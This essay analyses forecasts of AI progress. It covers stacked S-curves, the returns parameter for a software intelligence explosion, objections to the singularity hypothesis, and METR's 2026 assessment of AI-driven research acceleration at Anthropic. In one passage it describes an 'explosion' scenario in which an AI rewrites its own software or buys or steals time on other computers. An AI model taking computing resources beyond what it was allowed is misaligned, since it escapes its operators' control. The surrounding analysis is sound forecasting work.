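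If each wave takes four years to make the same climb, the waves overlap so much that the total stays within about 1% of an exact exponential. Each technology still flattens, but nobody could tell from the total.

A new wave also has to grow faster than the envelope at first, because it starts small and must come to make up much of the total. In principle, forecasters could therefore look for a method that still contributes little but is improving faster than everything else.

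The envelope takes a different shape if *R* or *T* changes from one wave to the next.

| Successive waves | Example | Envelope |
|---|---|---|
| *R* and *T* constant | Ceilings rise tenfold every 3 years | Exponential, doubles every 11 months |
| *T* shrinks | Ceilings rise tenfold, and each gap is 20% shorter than the last, starting at 3 years | Superexponential, infinite after 15 years |
| *R* falls slowly | Ceilings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, every 3 years | Linear |
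| *R* falls quickly | Ceilings rise 10-fold, then 3.2-fold, then 1.8-fold and so on, every 3 years | Levels off at 100 times the first ceiling |
| No next wave | The airspeed record since 1976 | Flat |

Yudkowsky's series of two years, one year and six months is a stack with *R* = 2 in which *T* halves each time, so foom is a special case of the arithmetic of stacked sigmoids. The two models differ in how *R* and *T* change once AI does the research.

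### Stacks that speed up

Kurzweil, whom Yudkowsky associated with smooth exponentials, expected the growth rate to rise. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argued that each paradigm, such as putting ever smaller transistors on a chip, grows exponentially until it exhausts its potential, and then another takes over. By his count, the integrated circuit was computing's fifth paradigm, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 machines from across the twentieth century. Speed per thousand dollars doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966 and every year by 2001.

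Kurzweil also estimated that the time between paradigm shifts across technology as a whole was halving every decade. This claim is much weaker than a halving with every wave. Suppose *R* is 10 and *T* starts at three years. If *T* halves every decade, there are about 5 waves in the first decade, 10 in the second and 19 in the third. Growth becomes enormous but stays finite at every date, and Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would remain finite. If each gap is instead half as long as the one before, infinitely many waves fit into six years.

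Kurzweil's evidence for the shrinking gaps is weak. He chose the entries in his list of paradigm shifts himself, and they run from the first cells through the wheel to the World Wide Web. People know recent history in more detail and so divide it into more steps, which makes the gaps look shorter toward the present even if nothing has sped up. The computing data are better because they at least measure the same thing throughout. Sood and colleagues found that recent technologies improved faster than older ones. This somewhat supports acceleration, but faster improvement within each technology doesn't show that new ones arrive sooner.

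Hanson applied a similar idea to the whole economy in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He fitted 54 estimates of world output, covering two million years, with three modes of growth, each with a constant doubling time.

| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes the largest | Gain in world output from this mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC | About 480-fold |
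| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 | Over 590-fold |

These modes are exponentials without ceilings, and each dominates until a faster one outgrows it. They still behave like an accelerating stack. The gain per mode, which corresponds to *R*, is a few hundred each time, while each mode grows more than a hundred times faster than the last. If another mode follows the same pattern, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson estimated transition dates of 2067, 2075 and 2120 by assuming that industry lasts for as many doublings as earlier modes did. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote that the data "weakly" suggest such a change within the next century.

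Hanson checked the method by using only the data up to 1900. His preferred model then gave a doubling time of 6.4 years for industry, almost the same as with the full data, but it had industry becoming the largest mode in about 2060 instead of 2020. It predicted that world output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, when the actual growth was 37-fold. A simple sum of four exponentials came much closer, predicting 35-fold growth. Hanson concluded that growth rates were easier to estimate than dates.

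The preferred model has fit growth since 2000 poorly. When two modes are equally large, its formula gives the average of their growth rates, so around 2020 the world economy should have been doubling about every twelve and a half years. It actually grew by about 3% a year, a doubling time of more than 20 years.

Smooth acceleration fit Hanson's data even worse. The best hyperbola reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, against 1.7% for the three modes. The three-mode formula fits better partly because it has eight adjustable constants, while a hyperbola has two or three. In *a note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky writes that the speed-up could reflect either continuous acceleration or a fundamentally new mode. The difference matters for forecasts because a new mode can start without any earlier rise in the growth rate.

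Hanson's point about UberTool was that most bursts of improvement end without changing the growth rate of the whole economy, and it also applies here. A forecaster who looks for the next wave among the fastest-growing methods will find many candidates that fail.

### Adding waves and multiplying them

The envelope above is a sum of waves, but waves can combine in other ways. Hanson used a formula from economics, (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*), where *x* and *y* are the old and new modes. When *a* is 1, the two add. When *a* is very large, only the larger one counts, as with jets and propellers. When *a* is close to zero, each makes the other more productive, so the result behaves much like a product.

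In his data, the value was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and labour, and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. The second change was far more gradual because better farming freed workers for factories, and factories supplied better tools to farms.

AI methods also seem to help each other. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), the authors treat the capability of a language model as a product of two sigmoids. One stands for the base model, which learns mainly by predicting huge amounts of text. The other stands for reasoning, which comes from training a model to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. With their symbols slightly simplified, the time horizon is

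*h* = *γ*₁ · *b* · (1 + *γ*₂*r*)

where *b* and *r* are logistic functions of the release date and *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ are constants. For a model without reasoning training, *r* is zero and the base model determines the horizon.

Suppose a base model has a horizon of one hour and reasoning raises it to ten. If the base model's horizon then doubles, the total rises to 20 hours if reasoning multiplies the horizon by ten, but only to 11 if reasoning adds nine hours. Multiplication seems more realistic here, since a weak base model has little to reason with.

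Multiplication also lets every wave be the same size. If each wave is a factor that climbs from 1 to 10, for example, each one raises capability tenfold. If the waves were added instead, each would have to be much larger than all the earlier ones combined to raise capability that much.

### Theorem 3.1

Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simpler product, in which *k* logistic curves have evenly spaced inflection points:

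*f*(*x*) = *σ*(*x* − *α*) · *σ*(*x* − 2*α*) · … · *σ*(*x* − *kα*)

Here *x* is time, *σ*(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)), and the spacing *α* is at least 2. Each factor rises from almost zero toward a limit of one. The theorem gives upper and lower bounds for three phases.

- Up to *x* = 0, *f* grows like e^(*kx*). It stays between a fifth of e^(*kx*) · e^(−*αk*(*k*+1)/2) and the whole of it.
- Between *jα* and (*j* + 1)*α*, for any *j* from 0 to *k* − 1, *f* lies between e^(−*α*(*k*−*j*+1)(*k*−*j*)/2)/20 and e^(−*α*(*k*−*j*−1)(*k*−*j*)/2). Ge and colleagues summarise this phase as roughly e^(−*α*(*k* − *x*/*α*)²/2).
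- After the last inflection point, at *kα*, *f* stays between a quarter and one.

The growth rate of *f* falls during the middle phase, although the name Ge and colleagues give this phase when they introduce the theorem, "squared exponential growth", suggests acceleration. Multiplying out the exponent in the summary formula gives −*αk*²/2 + *kx* − *x*²/(2*α*), where the *x*² term has a minus sign. The growth rate is the slope of this exponent, *k* − *x*/*α*, which falls by one every time *x* increases by *α*. After the theorem, they do write that the base of the exponential "decays" during this phase.

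The bounds for the middle phase are too far apart to show the slowdown clearly, but we can derive it directly from the product. The growth rate of a single factor *σ*(*x* − *iα*) is 1 − *σ*(*x* − *iα*). This is close to one well before the factor's inflection point, exactly a half at that point and close to zero well after it. The product's growth rate is the sum of its factors' growth rates, so it roughly equals the number of factors that have not yet reached their inflection points.

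With three factors, a spacing of 4 and *x* in years, *f* doubles about every 2.8 months at the start. After the first inflection point it doubles every 4.2 months, and after the second every 8.3 months. After the third, it soon stops growing. With a fixed set of such factors, growth therefore slows from the beginning and is never steadily exponential after the first inflection point.

It is less clear that AI progress works this way, because in the theorem every factor is already growing at the start. Reasoning, for example, would have contributed a full unit of growth per year long before anyone trained a model to reason. The formula also cannot sensibly add a newly discovered factor. If the factor's inflection point lay eight units in the future, including it would multiply today's capability by about 0.0003, as though the discovery had made AI 3,000 times worse.

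The formula that Ge and colleagues apply to real models avoids this problem, because 1 + *γ*₂*r* equals 1 when there is no reasoning. Such a factor has no effect before its wave, raises the growth rate during it, and leaves capability permanently higher afterwards. If a factor that climbs from 1 to *R* arrives every *T* years, the envelope grows at ln(*R*)/*T*, as it does when waves add. The slowdown in the theorem therefore comes from having a fixed list of factors that all start together, not from multiplying sigmoids.

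In both versions, growth ends when new factors stop arriving. Ge and colleagues, whose fit to METR's data projected that progress would level off soon, write that only AI experts can judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely.

### Which waves has AI had?

A typical list of sigmoids in AI progress has four. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, took off in 2012, when such a network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The transformer followed in 2017. From about 2019, companies scaled up pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, by using more data and much larger models. Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching right answers, arrived with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. The gaps between these advances are five, two and five years.

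These four mostly built on one another rather than replacing one another as jets replaced propellers, which is a point in favour of multiplying. A transformer is a deep neural network, large-scale pretraining mostly uses transformers, and reasoning training starts from a pretrained model. The transformer is the closest to a wave in Foster's sense, because it replaced an older design, the recurrent network, for most language tasks.

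The boundaries between waves are also uncertain. Ge and colleagues note that people were already getting models to write out their reasoning some time before o1, so the reasoning wave could start in 2022 or in 2024. They use two factors, base models and reasoning. They say each could be split further into data, network design and training methods, but too little is publicly known about the best models for them to do so.

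Dividing the same history into more waves doesn't change the past growth rate. A tenfold gain every three years and a 2.15-fold gain every year both give a doubling time of 11 months. But if the next wave takes twice as long as usual, progress falls three years behind in the first case and one year behind in the second. A forecaster who believes in a few big waves should therefore give more weight to late dates than one who believes in many small ones, even if they agree about the trend so far.

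The time horizon data don't go back far enough to show how many waves there have been. METR's series starts with GPT-2 in 2019, when deep learning and the transformer were already well established. Of the steps on the usual list, it covers only the one from scaling to reasoning, and a single gap isn't enough to estimate a typical *T*.

A better test would be to keep improving an old method on its own and see whether progress levels off. Aviation enthusiasts did this with propeller planes, which is how we know the piston engine's limit was real. The equivalent for AI would be to keep scaling base models without reasoning training. Ge and colleagues think base models did plateau, because scaling them became too expensive. If so, the limit is partly economic, and cheaper chips or bigger budgets would raise it. The airspeed record shows that such a limit can last for decades, but spending on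 AI has not stopped the way spending on faster planes did.

### What the model rules out

Enough sigmoids can fit any rising series exactly, because each increase in the data can have its own very steep S-curve. A good fit to the past is therefore no evidence for the model. Without further assumptions, the model rules out only that one method keeps improving forever, which hardly anyone in this debate believes.

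The model makes testable predictions only if someone specifies the waves in advance. With *R* = 10 and *T* = 3 years, a ten-thousandfold gain should take about twelve years. If the gain took only three years, or if there were no progress for ten, those constants would be wrong. The product in Theorem 3.1 gives a sharper prediction because its growth rate can only fall. A lasting decrease in the doubling time of AI capability would therefore refute it for any number of factors.

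People who understand how a technology works can also predict its ceiling in advance. As Astral Codex Ten points out, a good engineer could have calculated roughly how fast ramjets can go, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for a successor. Nobody can yet do the same for reasoning training. Researchers know what data centres cost, but they don't know why larger models keep improving so regularly or when this might stop. A recent bend in the data is much weaker evidence of a ceiling than a limit set by physics or a budget.

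Defenders of the model can always save it by changing *R* and *T* afterwards. If progress speeds up, they can say that the waves now come closer together. But if AI research keeps shortening the gaps by a fixed fraction, the stack reaches infinity at a finite date, just as in Yudkowsky's series. Anyone who believes the gaps shrink this way has accepted foom, and can disagree with Yudkowsky only about how long the gaps are now and how quickly they shrink.

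## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Whether the gaps between waves keep shrinking depends on how much an AI gains from working to improve itself. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He wanted each side to write down a curve relating investment to returns, rather than offer more comparisons like those in his 2008 debate with Hanson. Historical evidence could then rule out some of the curves.

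Yudkowsky sketched three cases. In a "fizzle", the gain is only the logarithm of the work invested. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work bring a gain of 6.908. Reinvesting that gain raises it to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In a "combustion", AIs join the world economy and gradually speed it up until it doubles in somewhere between a month and a year, but no single AI matters much. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In an "explosion", one AI improves itself quickly by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing time on other computers.

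Yudkowsky also pointed out that about 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's pile came late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. The prompt neutrons alone gave a *k* of 0.9946, so the reaction needed the late ones to keep going and took two minutes to double. If prompt neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The speed of a chain reaction depends on both *k* and how long each round takes. An AI can improve its software quickly, but better chips may need a new factory. Yudkowsky's explosion starts with the quick improvements, so much of the later work is about what would happen if AI could improve only its software, on a fixed stock of chips.

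### The returns parameter

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put this question in a form that data can help answer, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Let *S* be the level of AI software, meaning how much research the AI can do on a given set of chips. If a new version does the same work with half the computing power, *S* has doubled, because the same chips can run twice as many copies. Let *E* be all the research effort that has ever gone into the software. The returns parameter *r* is the number of times *S* doubles when *E* doubles, so in suitable units

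*S* = *E*^*r*

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort accumulates in proportion to *S*:

d*E*/d*t* = *aS*

where *a* is a constant. Differentiating the equation for *S* gives d*S*/d*t* = *rE*^(*r* − 1) · d*E*/d*t*. Since *E* = *S*^(1/*r*), this becomes

d*S*/d*t* = *ar* · *S*^(2 − 1/*r*)

Dividing by *S* gives the relative growth rate, *ar* · *S*^(1 − 1/*r*). If *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises as the software gets better, and growth is hyperbolic. If *r* is 1, the growth rate is constant. If *r* is below 1, the growth rate falls as the software gets better.

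The same result follows without calculus. Each doubling of the software takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long. In the table of Yudkowsky's series above, a doubling that needs 50% more work than the last corresponds to an *r* of about 1.7, and one that needs 150% more corresponds to about 0.76.

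The next table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Software after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% less | Infinite after 2.7 months |
| 1.2 | 11% less | Infinite after 9.2 months |
| 1 | The same | 4,096 times better |
| 0.8 | 19% more | 114 times better |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 13 times better |

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that anything between fizzling out and exploding would take a coincidence. This is true of steady exponential growth, which requires *r* to be exactly 1. But when *r* is 0.8, software still becomes 114 times better in a year, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. Forethought also describes how growth could stay close to exponential without a coincidence. People might restrict AI research when it seemed too fast and relax the rules when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened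 and loosened lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

When *r* is below 1, progress fades only if the stock of chips stays fixed. If computing power grows exponentially, effort accumulates in proportion to software times computing power, and software eventually grows exponentially too. Software then doubles *r*/(1 − *r*) times for each doubling of computing power, or four times at *r* = 0.8 and once at *r* = 0.5. The pace of software progress therefore depends on how fast companies can add chips when *r* is below 1.

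### Why a foom is also a sigmoid

Better software can improve what a fixed set of chips can do only up to a limit. At that limit *r* is zero, because more research no longer helps. So *r* must eventually fall, and a foom then levels off like any other sigmoid.

Suppose *r* starts at 2 and falls by 0.1 with each doubling of the software, so that it reaches zero after 20 doublings, at about a million times the starting level. If the first doubling takes a month, the ninth takes about eight days. After ten doublings, which take less than five months in total, *r* is down to 1 and the software is a thousand times better than at the start. Progress then slows sharply. The sixteenth doubling takes almost four months and the eighteenth about ten years.

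Now suppose *r* starts at 2 again but reaches zero after only four doublings, at 16 times the starting level. The first doubling takes one month, the second takes slightly longer and the third takes two months. Progress never speeds up, although *r* is above 1 for the first two doublings. For foom to happen, *r* therefore has to be high when AI takes over the research and stay high for many doublings.

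This equation can produce both models, and the dispute is about how high the ceiling is and how soon *r* falls below 1 on the way there. Forethought sees no good reason for the ceiling to lie just above the first AI that can do all AI research. Humans are probably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible. Training such an AI will also probably take far more computation than a human brain uses before adulthood, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

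These arguments make a high ceiling plausible, but they provide little evidence about *r* on the way up. In the example with 20 doublings, *r* drops below 1 with half of them still to come.

The date of the trigger also matters, because human researchers are already using up the easier improvements. The longer they stay in charge, the lower *r* may be, so *r* is more likely to start above 1 if AI takes over the research early.

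### How large is *r*?

We can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. If yearly effort grows at a steady rate for long enough, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so *r* is roughly the rate of software improvement divided by the growth rate of yearly effort.

Forethought considers Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition the most relevant. Epoch AI used the number of researchers in the field to represent effort. The efficiency of image recognition programs doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI's median estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a 5th percentile of 0.8 and a 95th of 2.4.

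Epoch AI's central estimates of *r* for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson made a rougher calculation for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm improved by 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, so *r* was around 4.

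They then adjusted the numbers upward. Methods that improve a model after its main training multiply the gains from better training, which might double *r*. Efficiency measures also mostly miss the new abilities that software research gives AI, and counting these might double *r* again. Their best guess was that *r* is between 1 and 4. The *r* for chips has been even higher, at about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022.

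All the software estimates come from a period in which computing power grew quickly, so researchers could run more and larger experiments every year. Larger computers also made new kinds of algorithm worth trying and let researchers pick the easiest improvements at each new scale. With a fixed stock of chips, both advantages would disappear, so Eth and Davidson lowered their range to between 0.5 and 2.

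This range runs from half the critical value to twice it, so it leaves the main question almost completely open. The adjustments are much less certain than the measurements, because they rest on the judgement of two people. Eth and Davidson thought an explosion with fixed chips was "at least decently likely" but were not confident either way.

### Experiments and training runs

A simple formula shows how much experiments could matter. Suppose research effort accumulates at a rate of *L*^*α* · *K*^(1 − *α*), where *L* is research labour, *K* is the computing power available for experiments and *α* is between zero and one. If AI supplies the labour and *K* is fixed, effort accumulates in proportion to *S*^*α* instead of *S*. The same steps as before give

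d*S*/d*t* ∝ *S*^(1 + *α* − 1/*r*)

so growth accelerates only if *αr* is above 1. If labour and experiments matter equally, *α* is 0.5 and *r* has to be above 2. Halving Forethought's range of 1 to 4 in this way gives 0.5 to 2, the same as Eth and Davidson's reduced range.

Better software can also reduce the computing power that an experiment needs. If every doubling of *S* halves it, researchers can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, and the condition goes back to *r* above 1. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. Forethought gives the example of OpenAI, which predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Neither helps if an idea works only at the largest scale, because a full-scale test uses most of the chips no matter how efficient the software is.

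Training the most powerful models can also take several months, and if every generation takes that long, the loop can't run in weeks. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a larger model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes two-thirds as long as the one before, even an endless series of runs takes only six months in total. Training time would then delay an explosion but not prevent it, provided that runs can keep getting shorter without making the models worse.

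### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth will accelerate for long enough to matter. He points out how much the usual models assume. In one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim like this needs very strong evidence, and that its supporters haven't provided it.

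One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch go first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He adds that AI researchers would have the same trouble, because easy ideas run out no matter who is doing the research.

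The returns parameter already takes this into account. For any finite *r*, each doubling needs more work than the last, and progress accelerates only if AI's capacity for work grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's own example of Moore's law illustrates this. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep chips improving at the same pace rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Chips doubled about 21 times in the same period, at one doubling every two years. That makes *r* about 5, which agrees with the estimates for hardware above. Although ideas for better chips got harder to find, progress would have accelerated if the chips had been doing the research.

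Thorstad's second worry is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time shrinks to nothing while the last tenth stays the same, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Hardware also has bottlenecks, such as mines, factories and power supplies. A software explosion could avoid these for a while because it uses existing chips, but experiments could still slow it down. In the formula above, more labour always helps, even with fixed *K*. If some experiments are indispensable and can't be run with less compute, more labour eventually stops helping, and the formula overestimates progress.

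Eth and Davidson also expect *r* to fall to zero, so they and Thorstad disagree less about physical limits than they seem to. Thorstad thinks growth is likely to slow before AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Neither side has calculated where the limit lies.

He also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the resources behind it. For instance, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

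Part of this is a matter of scale, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds. Eth and Davidson also avoid measuring intelligence by counting an improvement as a doubling if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies of the AI would. But Thorstad can still question whether twice as many copies would make twice as many discoveries, since extra researchers often duplicate each other's work, and the basic equation ignores this.

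Thorstad's most useful point for judging *r* is his criticism of another philosopher, David Chalmers. Chalmers suggested that a more intelligent designer can make a proportionately more intelligent system, and his example compared the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that one example from the early days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, can't show that the pattern continues. The estimates of *r* have the same limitation. They cover years when people did the research and AI was below human level at most of it, but foom depends on what *r* will be many doublings later.

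### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on evidence from inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

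METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that perhaps 80% of the current speed-up was due to AI, and said other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a log scale, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier because of METR's findings.

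The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations for the lower number. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

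Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that data from the public models alone could fit a single jump at the release of Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. Data on Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation much harder to believe. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

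Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR lists what it could and couldn't discuss, and says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

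The redactions matter most for *r*. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders have to take METR's word on bottlenecks and on AI's share of the speed-up, though they can partly check the index scores.

In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

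### Why a speed-up doesn't settle the value of *r*

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than twice the labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, divides progress into growth in training compute and better software. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast for total progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the software speedup. Faster research also uses up easy ideas faster, so Cotra guesses that the increase in labour is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelvefold.

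An increase in labour that size could start an explosion, but it can speed up progress even if *r* isn't above 1. Suppose cumulative research effort stands at 1 and would double to 2 within a year without AI. Now suppose AI makes everyone three times as productive, in a single permanent step. In the first year they add 3 units instead of 1, which takes the total to 4. The total has doubled twice instead of once, so software improves twice as fast that year as it would have without AI.

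In the following year, people alone would have added 2 units, but with AI they add 6. The total rises from 4 to 10, or about 1.3 doublings. The year after that, it rises by about 1.1 doublings. Changing *r* doesn't affect these ratios, because it multiplies the old pace and the new one equally. So a single improvement in productivity, with no feedback, can double progress for a year before the speedup fades.

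The faster pace will last only if AI's contribution keeps growing, as Cotra also points out. At Anthropic it probably has been growing, but partly because the company has been training its models with more computing power, whereas *r* describes what happens when only the software improves.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that growth in research compute accounts for some of the acceleration METR attributed to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and a company has a strong reason to give them more when they become more productive. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 times research compute^0.45. After allowing for a likely increase in research compute, he puts AI's share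 below 50%, compared with METR's 80%.

### Davidson's three stages

Davidson (2026), who had estimated *r* with Eth the year before, thinks METR's report is more informative about when AI will take over AI research than about what happens afterwards. In *Updates from METR report*, he now expects full automation considerably sooner, because AI is better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He has become only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

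He divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Suppose labour grows as *S*^*β*, where *S* is the level of software, effort accumulates as labour^*α*, and software grows as cumulative effort^*r*. Then, with a fixed supply of chips, the loop accelerates when *αβr* is above 1.

Davidson thinks the link from better AI to more labour is much stronger than he used to believe. A moderate rise in ECI greatly increased the amount of useful research AI could do, so *β* seems high.

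Davidson argues that the doubled pace rules out the most pessimistic view of how labour adds to total effort, in which research can go no faster than its computing power allows, because progress sped up when labour did, even though compute growth didn't. Tadepalli's point weakens this argument, because if Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing power, labour wasn't the only input that sped up. Davidson still thinks a shortage of computing power could hold research back later. He also thinks many new algorithms may depend on larger training runs, although METR's finding about bottlenecks counts somewhat against this.

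He raises his estimate of the last link, from effort to better AI, only a little. Reinforcement learning made some recent progress easier, so the same effort brought more improvement. Someone who doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up should raise this estimate by more, because something else must then have made progress faster. But the easier progress could also be the steep part of one sigmoid, in which case *r* will fall again when reinforcement learning reaches its limits.

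A small change in assumptions can move the product of the three exponents from below 1 to above it. With *β* = 1.5 and *r* = 1.2, the product is 0.9 if *α* is 0.5 and 1.08 if *α* is 0.6. Davidson thinks an explosion may or may not happen, but even without one, he expects AI progress to become two to three times faster once AI does all of the research.

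## Telling an exponential from an early sigmoid

On a logarithmic axis, foom should eventually bend the trend upward, and the end of a wave should bend it downward. Forecasters can rarely tell from past data which bend is coming, because a logistic curve stays very close to an exponential for most of its rise.

### How far a logistic falls behind

The formula for the logistic is

*x* = *L*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

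where *L* is the ceiling, *m* is the date of the inflection point and *k* is the early growth rate. Long before *m*, the exponential term in the denominator is huge and the 1 hardly matters, so the curve is almost identical to

*y* = *L* · e^(*k*(*t* − *m*))

This is the matching exponential, the path that growth would have taken without a ceiling. Dividing *x* by *y* gives

*x*/*y* = 1/(1 + e^(*k*(*t* − *m*))) = 1 − *x*/*L*

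So the fraction by which the logistic falls short of its matching exponential equals the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. The last column of the table gives the delay, which is how much later the logistic reaches a given level than the exponential.

| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall | Delay, in doubling times |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.15 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.42 |
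| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 90% | 3.3 |

At its inflection point, a logistic curve is only one doubling below the exponential it matched early on, even though the measure can never double again. If the doubling time is four months, AI models at that stage arrive four months later than the exponential predicts, and one postponed release could cause the same delay.

The same equation gives the ceiling, which is the current level divided by the shortfall. If a time horizon of 16 hours is 10% below the matching exponential, the ceiling is 160 hours, or about a working month. If it is 1% below, the ceiling is 1,600 hours, or most of a working year. If it is level with the exponential or above it, there is no sign of a ceiling. An error of ten percentage points in one measurement can therefore make the difference between a ceiling of a month and no visible ceiling.

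In practice it is even harder, because forecasters don't know the matching exponential and have to estimate it from the same data, so the bend affects the fitted line too. For example, suppose a forecaster has nine perfect measurements of a logistic, one per doubling time, with the last at the inflection point. The best straight line through them on a logarithmic axis has a doubling time 12% longer than the true early one. The last measurement is 20% below the line, and all the others are within 14% of it. The line has an R² of 0.995, so an exponential can fit very well even when the curve has already reached its inflection point.

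*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) reports about 35,000 fits to artificial S-curves with random noise added. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one nine times out of ten. This helps someone studying a technology that has already slowed down, but it is less useful to a forecaster, because less than one doubling remains by the time the data cover half the range. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic to its time horizons. With data from only the left side of the curve, small changes in the data lead to wildly different ceilings.

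### How precise the measurements are

Time horizon estimates are much less precise than 10%. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it added to its chart in May 2026, runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Each end is a factor of about 2.5 from the interval's geometric midpoint. A logistic curve falls behind its matching exponential by that factor only when it reaches 60% of its ceiling.

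The trend is more certain than this interval suggests, because much of the error is shared between models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, explains why. Tasks that take people the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI. If METR happens to choose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the ratio between two models changes much less. Similarly, bathroom scales that read 5% too high still give the correct percentage change in someone's weight.

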